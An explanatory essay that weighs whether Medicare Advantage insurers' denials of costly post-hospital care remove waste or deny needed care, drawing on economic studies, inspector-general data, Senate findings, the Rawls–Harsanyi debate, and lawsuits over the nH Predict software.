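Researchers still use artificial records that resemble the hospital's data. With these records, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) found that training a model on chronic conditions instead of costs narrowed the racial gap by about half a condition per patient. The model trained on costs also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the model trained on conditions did not show this error. These figures don't describe real patients, but they suggest that a poor stand-in for need can cause errors for groups that nobody thought to check.

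Ordinary checks can miss this kind of mistake. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test because it is reliable and well measured. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision software, has evaluators compare a model's ranking with a measure of clinical need that doesn't come from the model's training data. If they have no such measure, the result counts as informative only.

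Illness records also have gaps. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with diabetes. A model trained on recorded diagnoses would understate the needs of uninsured people, much as the cost model understated those of Black patients.

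The sickest patients may also not be the ones an extra nurse would help most. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compared helping the people at highest risk with helping those who would benefit most. In some settings, choosing by risk was not the better policy under any of the extra weights it tested for high-risk people. Predicting illness was better than predicting cost, but illness is still a proxy for need.

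### If every harm had a price

The insurer can include h in its total only if it knows the harm happened. Hospitals missed 49% of the harm events that federal inspectors identified, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The inspectors found 299 events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff often did not consider the events to be harm, or said that recording them was not standard practice. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization among residents with Medicare, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of its findings.

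If hospitals missed harms at random, an insurer could roughly double the charge for each recorded harm and get the total about right. But a hospital with a narrow definition of harm will miss the same kinds of injury every time, and those injuries will still go uncharged. These figures also concern injuries during care. Harm from being refused treatment is harder to detect, because someone has to estimate how the patient would have done with it.

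An insurer that counts harm to the patient must also price it correctly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier model to a machine that counts everything people care about but weighs it wrongly. Its example is a restaurant run by a machine that counts both meals served and customers' satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the machine can sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves that such weights can exist, not that they are likely. Still, an insurer that priced harm at a tenth of its true value would accept up to $270,000 of harm to the patient to save $27,000.

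Pricing an injury by what people would pay to avoid it can repeat the hospital software's mistake, because poorer people can't afford to pay as much to avoid the same injury.

Suppose the insurer detects every harm and prices it correctly. A plan with 100,000 members could lower each person's premium by $1 a year by refusing a treatment, but one patient would suffer a loss valued at $60,000. Together the members would gain $100,000, so the correct total favors refusal by $40,000.

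Counting the patient's loss doesn't compensate her for it. If the plan also paid her $60,000, the other members would still be $40,000 ahead. Nobody would be worse off as long as money could make up for what she lost, which it couldn't if she died.

A defender of the counting view can answer that a large loss to one person is unfair, and that the insurer should have included this unfairness as another cost. The mathematics allows this, and Neth's version of the model explicitly allows true utility to include fairness. But the insurer's objective would then depend on how losses are distributed as well as how large they are. It would no longer be a plain sum of each person's costs, and replacing that sum is what defenders of the form view propose.

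## The case that cutting the most expensive cases removes waste

Defenders of the waste view start from the fact that budgets are finite. Suppose an insurer has $1 million left to spend. A $50,000 treatment that extends each patient's life by an average of one month would buy 20 months in total, while a $5,000 treatment that adds an average of half a month would buy 100. The opportunity cost of choosing the first treatment is the 100 months the insurer could have bought with the second.

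They add that overuse is most likely where it pays providers the most, for instance where a hospital earns a wide margin on long stays. An insurer looking for waste should therefore start with its largest bills. They see the resulting concentration of scrutiny, which worries defenders of the form view, as good targeting.

Calling expensive care wasteful can mean that it did patients no good, which is a factual claim. It can also mean that the care did some good, but less than the same money would have done for other people, which also requires a moral argument. The best evidence for the factual claim comes from long-term care hospitals, the kind in the opening example.

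### An industry built on a payment rule

In the early 1980s Medicare began paying ordinary hospitals a fixed amount per patient, based on diagnosis. Regulators exempted about 40 hospitals, mostly former tuberculosis and chronic disease hospitals, because their patients stayed so long that fixed payments might not have covered their costs. A hospital could qualify for the exemption on its average length of stay alone, whatever illnesses it treated.

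*Long-Term Care Hospitals* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2023) reports that there were more than 400 of these hospitals by 2014, 72% of them for-profit. Medicare paid them about $1,400 a day, compared with about $450 for a skilled nursing facility. Ordinary hospitals benefited too. They received largely the same payment however long a patient stayed, so they saved money by moving patients out early.

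### What happened when a long-term care hospital opened

Between 1998 and 2014, 186 local hospital markets got their first long-term care hospital. Einav and colleagues compared Medicare patients in each market before and after the opening, allowing for national changes over time. This method assumes each market would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend. They found no sign that the openings changed which patients the ordinary hospitals admitted.

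Few hospital patients go to a long-term care hospital, even when one is nearby. The researchers therefore used diagnoses and demographic details to predict which patients were likely to go, and gave those patients more weight. About four-fifths of the patients who went because a long-term care hospital had opened nearby would otherwise have gone to a skilled nursing facility, and most of the others would have gone home.

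| Outcome | Estimated effect of going to a long-term care hospital |
|---|---|
| Medicare spending on the whole episode of care | $29,583 more |
| Charges that Medicare did not cover | $2,420 more |
| Total days in hospitals and nursing facilities | 6.6 more (could be chance) |
| Probability of getting home within 90 days | 17.2 percentage points lower (could be chance) |
| Probability of dying within 90 days | 10.1 percentage points higher (could be chance) |

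Patients were unaffected or worse off on every outcome the researchers could measure. About 85% of what Medicare spent on these hospitals was extra spending, and the rest replaced care it would have bought elsewhere. Medicare spent $5.4 billion on them in 2014, which implies a saving of about $4.6 billion a year, or 1% of Medicare spending.

In *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018), the same economists had already shown how strongly payment affected when these hospitals discharged patients. Under a rule in force from 2007 to 2012, Medicare paid about $1,380 a day until the patient reached a threshold, on average after 22.6 days. On that day the hospital's total payment jumped by $13,625, and the hospital earned nothing for any further days. The share of patients who left rose from about 2% a day to 9% on the day of the jump. There had been no such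 spike while Medicare paid by the day, before late 2002.

The researchers found no compelling evidence that the timing of these discharges affected deaths. But the extra patients who left at the threshold were relatively healthy, so the result is weaker evidence about the sickest patients.

They also simulated other payment schedules. One would have cut Medicare's payments by 4.5% while raising the hospitals' profits by 5.1%. A harsher one, which lowered the fixed payment enough to remove the jump, would have saved 25% but might have driven hospitals to close or provide worse care. Both would have saved money by changing what Medicare pays, without an insurer refusing any patient.

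### What the measures could miss

The estimates in the study of openings rule out a fall in 90-day deaths of more than 2.6 percentage points, but they are too imprecise to rule out a smaller fall, which would still matter to patients. Even if deaths fell by the full 2.6 points, though, Medicare and patients together would pay about $1.2 million for each additional person alive after 90 days.

The researchers had no data on pain, disability or quality of life. They calculate that any unmeasured benefits would have to be worth about $1,100 a day to justify the extra cost, and argue that, given the industry's history, the burden of proof is on the hospitals. That is a reasonable position for someone setting Medicare's budget, but a patient who might regain the ability to walk could reasonably want evidence about those benefits before any cuts are made.

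Disability is a large part of what is at stake. In *Survival, Function, and Cognition After Hospitalization in Long-Term Acute Care Hospitals*, Jain, Gan and colleagues (2024) followed 396 middle-aged and older patients. Within two and a half years, four in five had died, had dementia, or needed help with at least two basic daily activities. The study followed only patients who went to these hospitals, so it can't show whether other care would have left them better or worse off.

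*Patient Outcomes After Long-Term Acute Care Hospital Closures* (Law, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) covers 8,404 Medicare patients who had spent at least four days on a ventilator. Half of the 90 hospitals had relied heavily on a long-term care hospital that closed, and the rest were similar hospitals that had not. After the closures, spending fell by about a tenth relative to the comparison hospitals, with no significant change in deaths or in days alive outside institutions.

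But the closures reduced transfers to long-term care hospitals by only 5.1 percentage points. If losing that option had raised the affected patients' risk of death by 20 percentage points, the overall death rate would have risen by about one point, which could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

The one worrying change was that do-not-resuscitate orders rose by 10.3 points among patients with a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the neck for a breathing tube. Law and colleagues could not tell whether more patients were getting the care they wanted or hospitals with fewer places to send patients were pressuring them.

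### What an average can hide

Suppose a long-term care hospital cut the risk of death by 40 percentage points for one patient in 20 and did nothing for the other 19. Average mortality would fall by two points, and the study of openings can't rule out a drop of that size. If an insurer cited the average to refuse all 20 requests, it would be wrong about that one patient, who might die as a result.

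Some researchers think they have found such a group. *Long-Term Acute Care Hospitals Prove Superior in Terms of Cost, Care* (Douglass, 2015) describes a study of patients with multiple organ failure who had spent at least three days in intensive care and were not on ventilators. These patients had lower mortality in long-term care hospitals, at similar or lower cost to Medicare. The researchers came from the hospitals' trade association, which has an interest in that result.

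Einav and colleagues looked for the same pattern and found no sign of it. Among patients who had been on a ventilator, they estimated that 90-day deaths were 22 points higher after a transfer to a long-term care hospital. Among other patients there was almost no difference, though the gap between the two groups could be chance. A large benefit for ventilated patients as a whole is therefore unlikely, but some smaller group that the researchers did not separate out could still benefit.

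They also could not estimate the effect on the roughly 20% of long-term care hospital patients who would have gone to one even if none had opened locally. If doctors and families chose a more distant hospital because they expected a large benefit, these patients could have the most to gain. However, markets that had more such patients before the opening did not show better results.

### From a type of hospital to one patient

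Patients who did not go to a long-term care hospital spent an average of 8.6 more days in the ordinary hospital and about 14 more days in a skilled nursing facility. The study therefore compares a long-term care hospital with a longer ordinary hospital stay, usually followed by a nursing facility. If an insurer refuses the long-term care hospital and the patient goes straight to a nursing facility, she gets less care than the patients in that comparison.

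In a 2008 letter that CMS (2011), the agency that runs Medicare, quoted to Congress, MedPAC argued that other providers could and did treat these cases, particularly the step-down units of ordinary hospitals. These units provide a level of care between intensive care and a general ward, which a nursing facility may not be able to offer.

Under traditional Medicare, ordinary hospitals mostly absorb the cost of the extra days, so some of the $4.6 billion that Medicare would save could become hospital expenses. The economists also count high prices as waste, even when those prices only move money from taxpayers to hospital owners. Ending such an overpayment saves Medicare money but doesn't free any nurses or beds.

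The quality of the alternative, a skilled nursing facility, varies by region. Makam, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Comparative effectiveness of long-term acute care hospital versus skilled nursing facility transfer* that these facilities may lack the experience and resources for very complex patients, especially in regions that rely heavily on long-term care hospitals.

The study of openings excluded Medicare Advantage members and proposes paying long-term care hospitals at nursing-facility rates. An insurer can still cite the research, but it did not test case-by-case refusals. Refusals would do less harm than the average suggests if reviewers picked out patients with little to gain, but reviewers who went by the size of the bill might pick out the sickest. The findings are a good reason to ask the 78-year-old woman's doctors what a long-term care hospital would add, which depends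 on her lungs and on what the nearest nursing facility can do for them.

### When expensive care does some good

Refusing expensive care that would achieve nothing takes no benefit away from the patient, so nobody needs a moral theory to defend it. The decision is harder when the patient would benefit but other people would benefit more from the money.

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both approached such conflicts by imagining people who must choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the rules with the highest average utility:

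(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

Here uᵢ measures how well life goes for person i by her own preferences. Rawls argued that people choosing between sets of rules should follow the maximin principle and rank each set by its worst outcome, the smallest uᵢ. Applied to a society, this becomes his difference principle, which judges institutions by how well the worst-off person does.

Harsanyi's argument concerns average well-being, so it supports cost-cutting less than it might seem to. In the earlier example, a plan's 100,000 members could each save $1 a year if it refused a treatment that one of them will need. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, each member has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being that patient. Paying $1 for coverage is worthwhile if a member values the loss from going untreated at more than $100,000, and a member who dislikes risk might pay even if the loss were smaller. By this standard,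 the plan should often cover rare, costly treatments, and Harsanyi's argument does not justify an insurer counting only its own bills.

His quarrel was with giving the worst-off absolute priority. A person who followed maximin in daily life, he wrote, would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane might crash on the way there. He also imagined two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle favors the cancer patient because he is worse off, while Harsanyi would treat the patient who could recover fully. (Rawls could answer that he designed the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for a doctor choosing between two patients.)

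Another of Harsanyi's examples is closer to the insurer's problem. An extremely expensive treatment would very slightly help one person with a severe intellectual disability, but paying for it would deprive others of higher education. The difference principle requires paying for the treatment no matter how many people miss out on higher education.

According to Harsanyi, Rawls knew about implications like these and thought them morally desirable. Rawls appealed to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. In his view, refusing someone help because others would benefit more treats that person as a mere means. Harsanyi replied that denying a person resources he had no prior claim to doesn't use him for anything, and that if it did, denying one person a large benefit to give another a trivial one would be a worse case of the same wrong.

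Rawls had also cautioned against relying on counterexamples. He thought every theory is probably wrong somewhere, so the test is which one is closest to right overall. Harsanyi accepted this defense for errors of detail, but not for errors in a theory's most basic principle.

Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about how to choose under uncertainty because they hold different moral ideals. Rawls's setup expresses autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare. Harsanyi himself allowed that his equal probabilities could be read as the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. If Moehler is right, better estimates of risk won't settle whether a plan should pay for a treatment that helps one very sick person a little.

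Many people would reject both theories. They don't think a tiny benefit to the worst-off person should override everything else, or that 100,000 savings of $1 can justify letting someone die. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to make sense of this in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, where he asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. On one reading, people raise their objections individually, so the members can't add up their objections to losing $1 to outweigh the patient's objection to losing her life.

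This protects the rare, costly patient when her loss is grave and everyone else's is trivial, but it is harder to apply to a whole insurance plan. If the plan covered 3,000 such treatments, and each cost every member $1 a year, every member would pay $3,000 a year. Some could reasonably object to that on their own behalf.

The objection to adding up small gains is also much weaker if the savings would pay for other people's lifesaving care, because those people face grave losses too. So the opportunity-cost argument depends on where the money goes. A Medicare Advantage plan that saves $27,000 on one patient might spend it on someone sicker, but it might also lower premiums or keep the money as profit. Anyone who defends the waste view by citing the benefit to other patients has to show that those patients receive it.

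### How to tell waste from need

The most useful evidence would come from comparing similar patients whose insurers made different decisions. Comparing all refused patients with all approved ones could mislead, because insurers may refuse healthier patients, who could do better than the approved group even if refusal harmed them.

Makam and colleagues faced a similar problem in a study of 3,503 patients from six Texas hospitals. Patients who went to a long-term care hospital were sicker than those who went to a skilled nursing facility, and more of them died within a year (40.9% compared with 35.0%). Their rate of death over time was 25% higher before any adjustment, 18% higher after adjusting for insurance records, and 12% higher after also adjusting for clinical details such as laboratory results. The 12% difference could be due to chance. The long-term care hospital patients still cost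 Medicare $16,689 more over the year.

A better test would use differences in approval that have little to do with how sick the patient is. If an insurer assigns requests to reviewers more or less at random, researchers could compare patients assigned to strict reviewers with those assigned to lenient ones. They could also compare regions before and after a payer introduces a review requirement, as Medicare's AI review pilot may allow.

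Researchers would have to follow everyone whose request was refused, including the large majority who never appeal, and record what care they received instead. They would also have to track more than deaths, since a patient can survive a refusal but lose the ability to live at home. Detecting a difference of two percentage points in a death rate near 30% would take roughly 8,000 patients in each group, and finding a small subgroup that benefits would take many more.

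## Whether insurers' denials fall on expensive care and on needed care

Medicare Advantage insurers deny expensive care after a hospital stay far more often than other care. The published figures show how often insurers deny care, how often patients appeal and how often those appeals succeed. They don't follow similar patients who got different decisions, so it is harder to tell whether patients needed the care they were denied.

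### Refusals by type of care

The figures come mainly from two reports that HHS OIG published in June 2026 on requests made in June 2024 to 19 insurers, which covered 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers received about 3,200 requests for long-term care hospitals and 19,400 for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, according to *OIG Report Highlights Concerns With IRF Denials, Overturns by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Dehoff, 2026). Inpatient rehabilitation facilities give intensive therapy to people recovering from conditions such as strokes and brain injuries.

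The table shows the refusal and appeal rates that KFF took from those reports, alongside what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023. The last row covers all of 2024 and comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| Type of care | Average cost of a stay | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Overturn rate | Refused, then reversed, per 100 requests |
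|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 8.4 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 7.2 |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 2.1 |
| All services | n/a | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 0.7 |

Neither KFF nor the inspector general published the last column. It is the product of the three percentages to its left.

Refusal rates rise with price, as the form view predicts, but not with the amount an insurer saves by refusing. At these prices, sending a patient to a skilled nursing facility instead of a rehabilitation facility saves about $8,000. Sending a patient home instead of to a skilled nursing facility saves about $14,000. That saving is larger because home care costs so little: 30 days of home health visits cost Medicare $1,907 on average in 2022, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.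 Yet insurers refused stays in rehabilitation facilities more than four times as often as stays in skilled nursing facilities.

These figures fit both the waste view and the form view. A defender of the waste view can argue that many patients who ask for intensive rehabilitation could manage with less, while few who ask for a nursing facility could manage at home. A defender of the form view can argue that denials depend on the saving an insurer can expect to keep, and that a refusal is easier to defend when the substitute is another facility with nurses.

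The 7.7% refusal rate for all services is a poor benchmark because it depends on how many routine requests insurers require. In 2024 UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Humana refused 5.8%, but UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Humana received 2.2, so both refused about 13 requests per 100 members. Elevance had the lowest refusal rate (4.2%) but received three requests per member, so it also refused about 13 per 100 members.

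Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports that insurers refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the marketplaces for individual insurance. UnitedHealth had the highest rate in Medicare Advantage, at 17%. These figures are higher than the 2024 rates, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2025 figures cover standard requests.

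A payer with no profit motive can also have a high refusal rate if it reviews only services it suspects are overused. Traditional Medicare, which keeps no profit, requires prior authorization for only a few services, mostly ones with a history of overuse. In fiscal year 2024 it refused 22.9% of those requests, three times the Medicare Advantage rate.

### Differences between insurers

All Medicare Advantage insurers are paid by capitation, but they refuse requests for care at very different rates. Aetna refused 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealthcare 71%, while the other 16 insurers averaged 42%, according to Fierce Healthcare. For rehabilitation facilities, the three largest insurers refused between 51% and 66% of requests, and the others averaged 41%.

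(Dehoff gives 43% as the average refusal rate for rehabilitation, against KFF's 54%. The two figures probably differ because one counts every insurer equally and the other counts every request equally. Averaging the rates of the three largest insurers with 41% for each of the other 16 gives 43.5%.)

Insurers' denial rates for skilled nursing facilities varied even more widely, from 0.4% to 23%. For-profit plans refused 13% of these requests and non-profit plans 8%, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, an article from LeadingAge, an association of providers that had asked the inspector general to investigate. This gap is consistent with a profit motive, but it is small compared with the differences between individual insurers, and the two kinds of plan may have different members.

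The fixed payment gives every insurer a reason to refuse expensive care, but it can't explain why one refuses twice as often as another. Insurers may differ in their patients, their contracts with hospitals, or how hard their managers push for denials.

### How many refusals were mistakes

Insurers refused and later reversed their decisions on about 8 of every 100 requests for a long-term care hospital, compared with 7 for rehabilitation and 2 for skilled nursing. The true rates of wrongful refusal could be higher or lower than these figures.

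They could be lower because some reversals don't correct a mistake. Some are tactical and protect a plan's public rating. In other cases, KFF points out, the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service, so the reviewer who refused it might have been right on the evidence in the file.

Most patients never appealed, so the number of reversals could have been higher. If uncontested refusals had been as likely to be overturned on appeal as contested ones, there would have been about 23 reversals per 100 requests for long-term care hospitals, 23 for rehabilitation and 11 for skilled nursing. These estimates may overstate reversals, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But they also leave out any cases where the plan wrongly upheld its own refusal.

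A 2022 inspector general's report, which the Senate investigators cite, avoided the problem of who appeals by examining a sample of refusals from 2019, whether or not anyone had contested them. It found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or an estimated 84,812 requests that year. More than 80% of appeals succeeded in 2019, so an overturn rate can be a very misleading measure of error. However, the 13% covers all services, and care after a hospital stay was among the areas where inspectors found the most wrongful refusals.

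Appeals succeeded least often for long-term care hospitals, the most expensive care. Patients lost nearly two-thirds of those appeals but won almost all of their appeals over skilled nursing. This partly supports the view that insurers were denying wasteful care, because if they were refusing the biggest bills regardless of need, the long-term care hospital denials should have been the easiest to overturn.

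Two facts weaken that inference. Patients appealed twice as large a share of long-term care hospital refusals, so the contested cases may have included more weak ones. Also, according to the Senate investigators, Medicare's policy manuals set out criteria for admission to skilled nursing and rehabilitation facilities but not to long-term care hospitals, so insurers usually rely on private companies' guidelines. Without a clear rule to cite, a patient must show that her illness is "complex enough", which makes her appeal harder to win.

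The evidence that insurers deny needed care is harder to dismiss for skilled nursing. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) treats the 95% overturn rate as a sign that insurers had at first refused some people medically necessary care. Insurers may have reversed some denials to avoid a dispute rather than because the denials were wrong. Even so, a first decision that insurers almost never defend on appeal does little to separate people who need care from people who don't.

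Even a patient who wins an appeal can lose time she needed. LeadingAge reports that appeals over skilled nursing took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. In *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, Henry quotes the inspector general's warning that people with brain injuries who wait longer for a rehabilitation facility tend to recover less function. That association may not be causal, because sicker patients may wait longer for other reasons.

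### Refusals for people who already live in nursing homes

Kinds of facility differ both in price and in why people need them, so comparing their denial rates doesn't isolate the effect of price. The inspector general's second report also compares patients who all requested skilled nursing care. Insurers denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else.

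Insurers refused skilled nursing stays more often for long-term residents, who are generally frailer than other members and have greater needs. The price of a stay doesn't obviously differ enough between the two groups to explain the gap.

According to LeadingAge, insurers gave two reasons. Some said residents could go back to their nursing home and get occasional nursing visits or outpatient therapy there. Others said people with severe conditions, including dementia, might be unable to participate meaningfully in daily therapy. LeadingAge thinks the cheaper substitute appeals to insurers because Medicare covers an entire skilled nursing stay, so the plan would have to pay for it.

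Both reasons could be sound for a particular patient. The inspector general plans to review a sample of case files, which could show how often the reasons were true.

### What the Senate investigators found

The 2024 Senate report covers 2019 to 2022 and the three largest insurers, which together enrolled nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. Over that period, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. This increase was not visible in its published rate for all services, which rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

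| Insurer | Skilled nursing, 2019 and 2022 | Rehabilitation, 2019 and 2022 | Long-term care hospital, 2019 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4%, 12.6% | 43.6%, 71.4% | 53.7%, 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1%, 6.3% | 55.4%, 51.3% | 57.3%, 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8%, 19.7% | 39.3%, 48.1% | 61.7%, 72.5% |

In both years, all three insurers denied care in long-term care hospitals most often and skilled nursing care least often. But only UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose steeply for every kind of care, and two of Humana's fell.

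Insurers refused requests for the most expensive care at the highest rate, but most refusals were for less expensive care. Applying the 2022 refusal rates to the number of requests gives about 17,000 refusals for long-term care hospitals, 69,000 for rehabilitation and 76,000 for skilled nursing. Long-term care hospitals, the most expensive of the three, accounted for only 11% of the refusals, while skilled nursing, the cheapest, accounted for nearly half.

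### How CVS valued a refusal

CVS's documents come closest to showing the savings calculation. In October 2022 the company estimated that automatically approving as many as 174,000 hospital and facility admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 per review avoided. It put the savings from refusing 225,000 requests for such admissions at $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 per refusal. Both estimates cover all of CVS's insurance business.

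At those values, reviews would pay for themselves if one in every 145 led to a refusal, and CVS refused about 15% of requests. The company's own figures thus illustrate the form view's fixed-cost argument, although the $76 leaves out the cost of fighting appeals, and the savings figure may not subtract what CVS spent on substitute care.

CVS faced the same trade-off when it tested an approval model in 2019. It scored the model by the staff costs it saved minus the "medical cost loss" from approving requests that reviewers would have refused. On one setting, the model made this mistake in 1.5% of cases and saved about $3.6 million on Medicare Advantage requests. On a setting that approved more requests, the rate rose to 2.1% and the model lost more than $400,000.

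Mistaken approvals were ten times as common for care after a hospital stay as for ordinary hospital admissions (5.2% compared with 0.5%). CVS's planners then suggested automatically approving just 2% of requests for post-hospital care, compared with 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions overall. The score didn't include a patient's loss from a delay or refusal, so this is also good evidence for the counting view. It isn't evidence that the model refused anyone, because requests that the software didn't approve went to human reviewers. CVS also didn't use the model for admissions until May 2023, when it applied the model only to skilled nursing facilities.

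In March 2022 CVS also set aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Between 2019 and 2022 the number of requests for care after a hospital stay that CVS reviewed grew by 57.5%, while its membership grew by about 40%. An insurer can refuse more people by reviewing more requests, even if its refusal rate barely changes.

### Training reviewers at Humana

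Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, and Senate investigators link the rise to training sessions in late 2021. In one session, more than 120 reviewers heard that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention" that deserved as much deliberation as a risky procedure.

Part of the 54% rise was a return to normal. Humana had suspended some reviews during the pandemic, which lowered its 2020 denial rate to 39.9%, and its 2022 rate was only about four percentage points above its 2019 rate. The investigators also acknowledge that the training reflected commonly used medical guidelines.

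One part of the training bears on whether the substitute was good enough. Reviewers considered a patient whom a skilled nursing facility might turn away because her needs were too complex or costly. The presentation noted that insurers usually approve a long-term care hospital for such a patient, but told reviewers that this was no reason to approve one, because she could stay in the ordinary hospital until a place became available. Waiting there may be medically safe, but it moves the cost of the wait to the hospital.

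Some reviewers objected to Humana letters that suggested hospice care to patients who had asked for a long-term care hospital. Hospice is for people expected to live six months or less, and traditional Medicare pays for it instead of the plan. Humana eventually made the suggestion optional. The guidelines Humana used required reviewers to consider hospice, so the suggestion wasn't simply a way to save money, but hospice was one of the few alternatives that would have cost the plan nothing.

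### What investigators know about nH Predict

nH Predict is a program that compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care she will need after leaving the hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, works for several insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth's parent company since 2020. The database behind the program covers about six million patients, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a commentary by a critic of the insurance industry.

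Senate investigators found a naviHealth document that projected 16.6 days of care for a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019. The patient's attorney said that naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day. A company presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while a patient was still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the program did not decide admissions, and that the presentation was wrong if it implied otherwise.

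Potter adds, citing news reports on internal documents, that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Under a target like that, the forecast would largely determine how long patients stayed, even if a person signed every refusal. The target would do the most harm to patients who heal unusually slowly, because they need more days than the average for similar patients. If ten similar patients needed 10 days each and two needed 40 each, the average would be 15, and a strict 15-day limit would give the ten more than enough time and leave the two 25 days short.

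The evidence that naviHealth raised refusals is mixed. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing requests was nine times as high in 2022, naviHealth's first full year of managing them, as in 2019. But the rate had already tripled by 2020, before UnitedHealthcare moved this work to naviHealth. In the inspector general's 2024 data, naviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests and refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. The gap of three to five points is large enough to investigate, but the insurers that hired naviHealth may have had different patients, and none of these figures separates the effect of the software from that of the people using it.

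UnitedHealthcare's model for automatically approving requests, which is separate from nH Predict, increased refusals in testing. The company attributed the increase to reviewers finding evidence against approval that the original review had missed. If the reviewers were right, the tool was finding waste, but the committee minutes don't show whether they were.

In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare team also discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal, with the stated aim of making correct decisions earlier. The investigators suspected that the company might correct only the cases likely to cause trouble. There is no evidence that it did, but this practice could make an insurer's overturn rate misleading. An insurer that approved everyone likely to win an appeal and refused everyone unlikely to file one could report almost no reversals while denying care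 to the patients least able to appeal.

### The lawsuits

Families of two deceased UnitedHealthcare members sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarizes their allegation that the company used nH Predict to refuse care in violation of its insurance agreements. The lead plaintiff's relative, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

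The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint. The figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients had therefore overturned fewer than 2 refusals in every 1,000, and the rest could have been right or wrong.

Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the claims that survived an early attempt to dismiss the case concern the wording of UnitedHealthcare's policies, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A jury could find that the company broke that promise without deciding whether any patient needed more care. Even if the jury found that physicians made every decision, some of those decisions might still have been wrong.

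Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge granted the families' requests for UnitedHealth documents, wholly or partly, in six of seven categories. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the families can represent a wider class of members (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the two sides were arguing over whether members could recover part of their premiums on the ground that they had overpaid for the insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

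As of late September 2026, the case had not reached trial, and Humana faced a similar class action over the same software. The documents UnitedHealth must produce could be more useful than the verdict if they show how often coordinators departed from the program's estimate and what happened to the patients.

### Paying reviewers a share of the savings

On January 1, 2026, traditional Medicare began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which requires prior authorization for selected services in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The services include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, treatments for orthopedic pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and devices for incontinence. KFF reports that Medicare chose services vulnerable to fraud or abuse and wants to test whether technology such as AI can help review them.

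Private companies review the requests, and Medicare pays each company a share of the spending it averts, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. Only a licensed clinician can decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's rules. The pilot excludes emergency care and services where a long delay would put patients at substantial risk.

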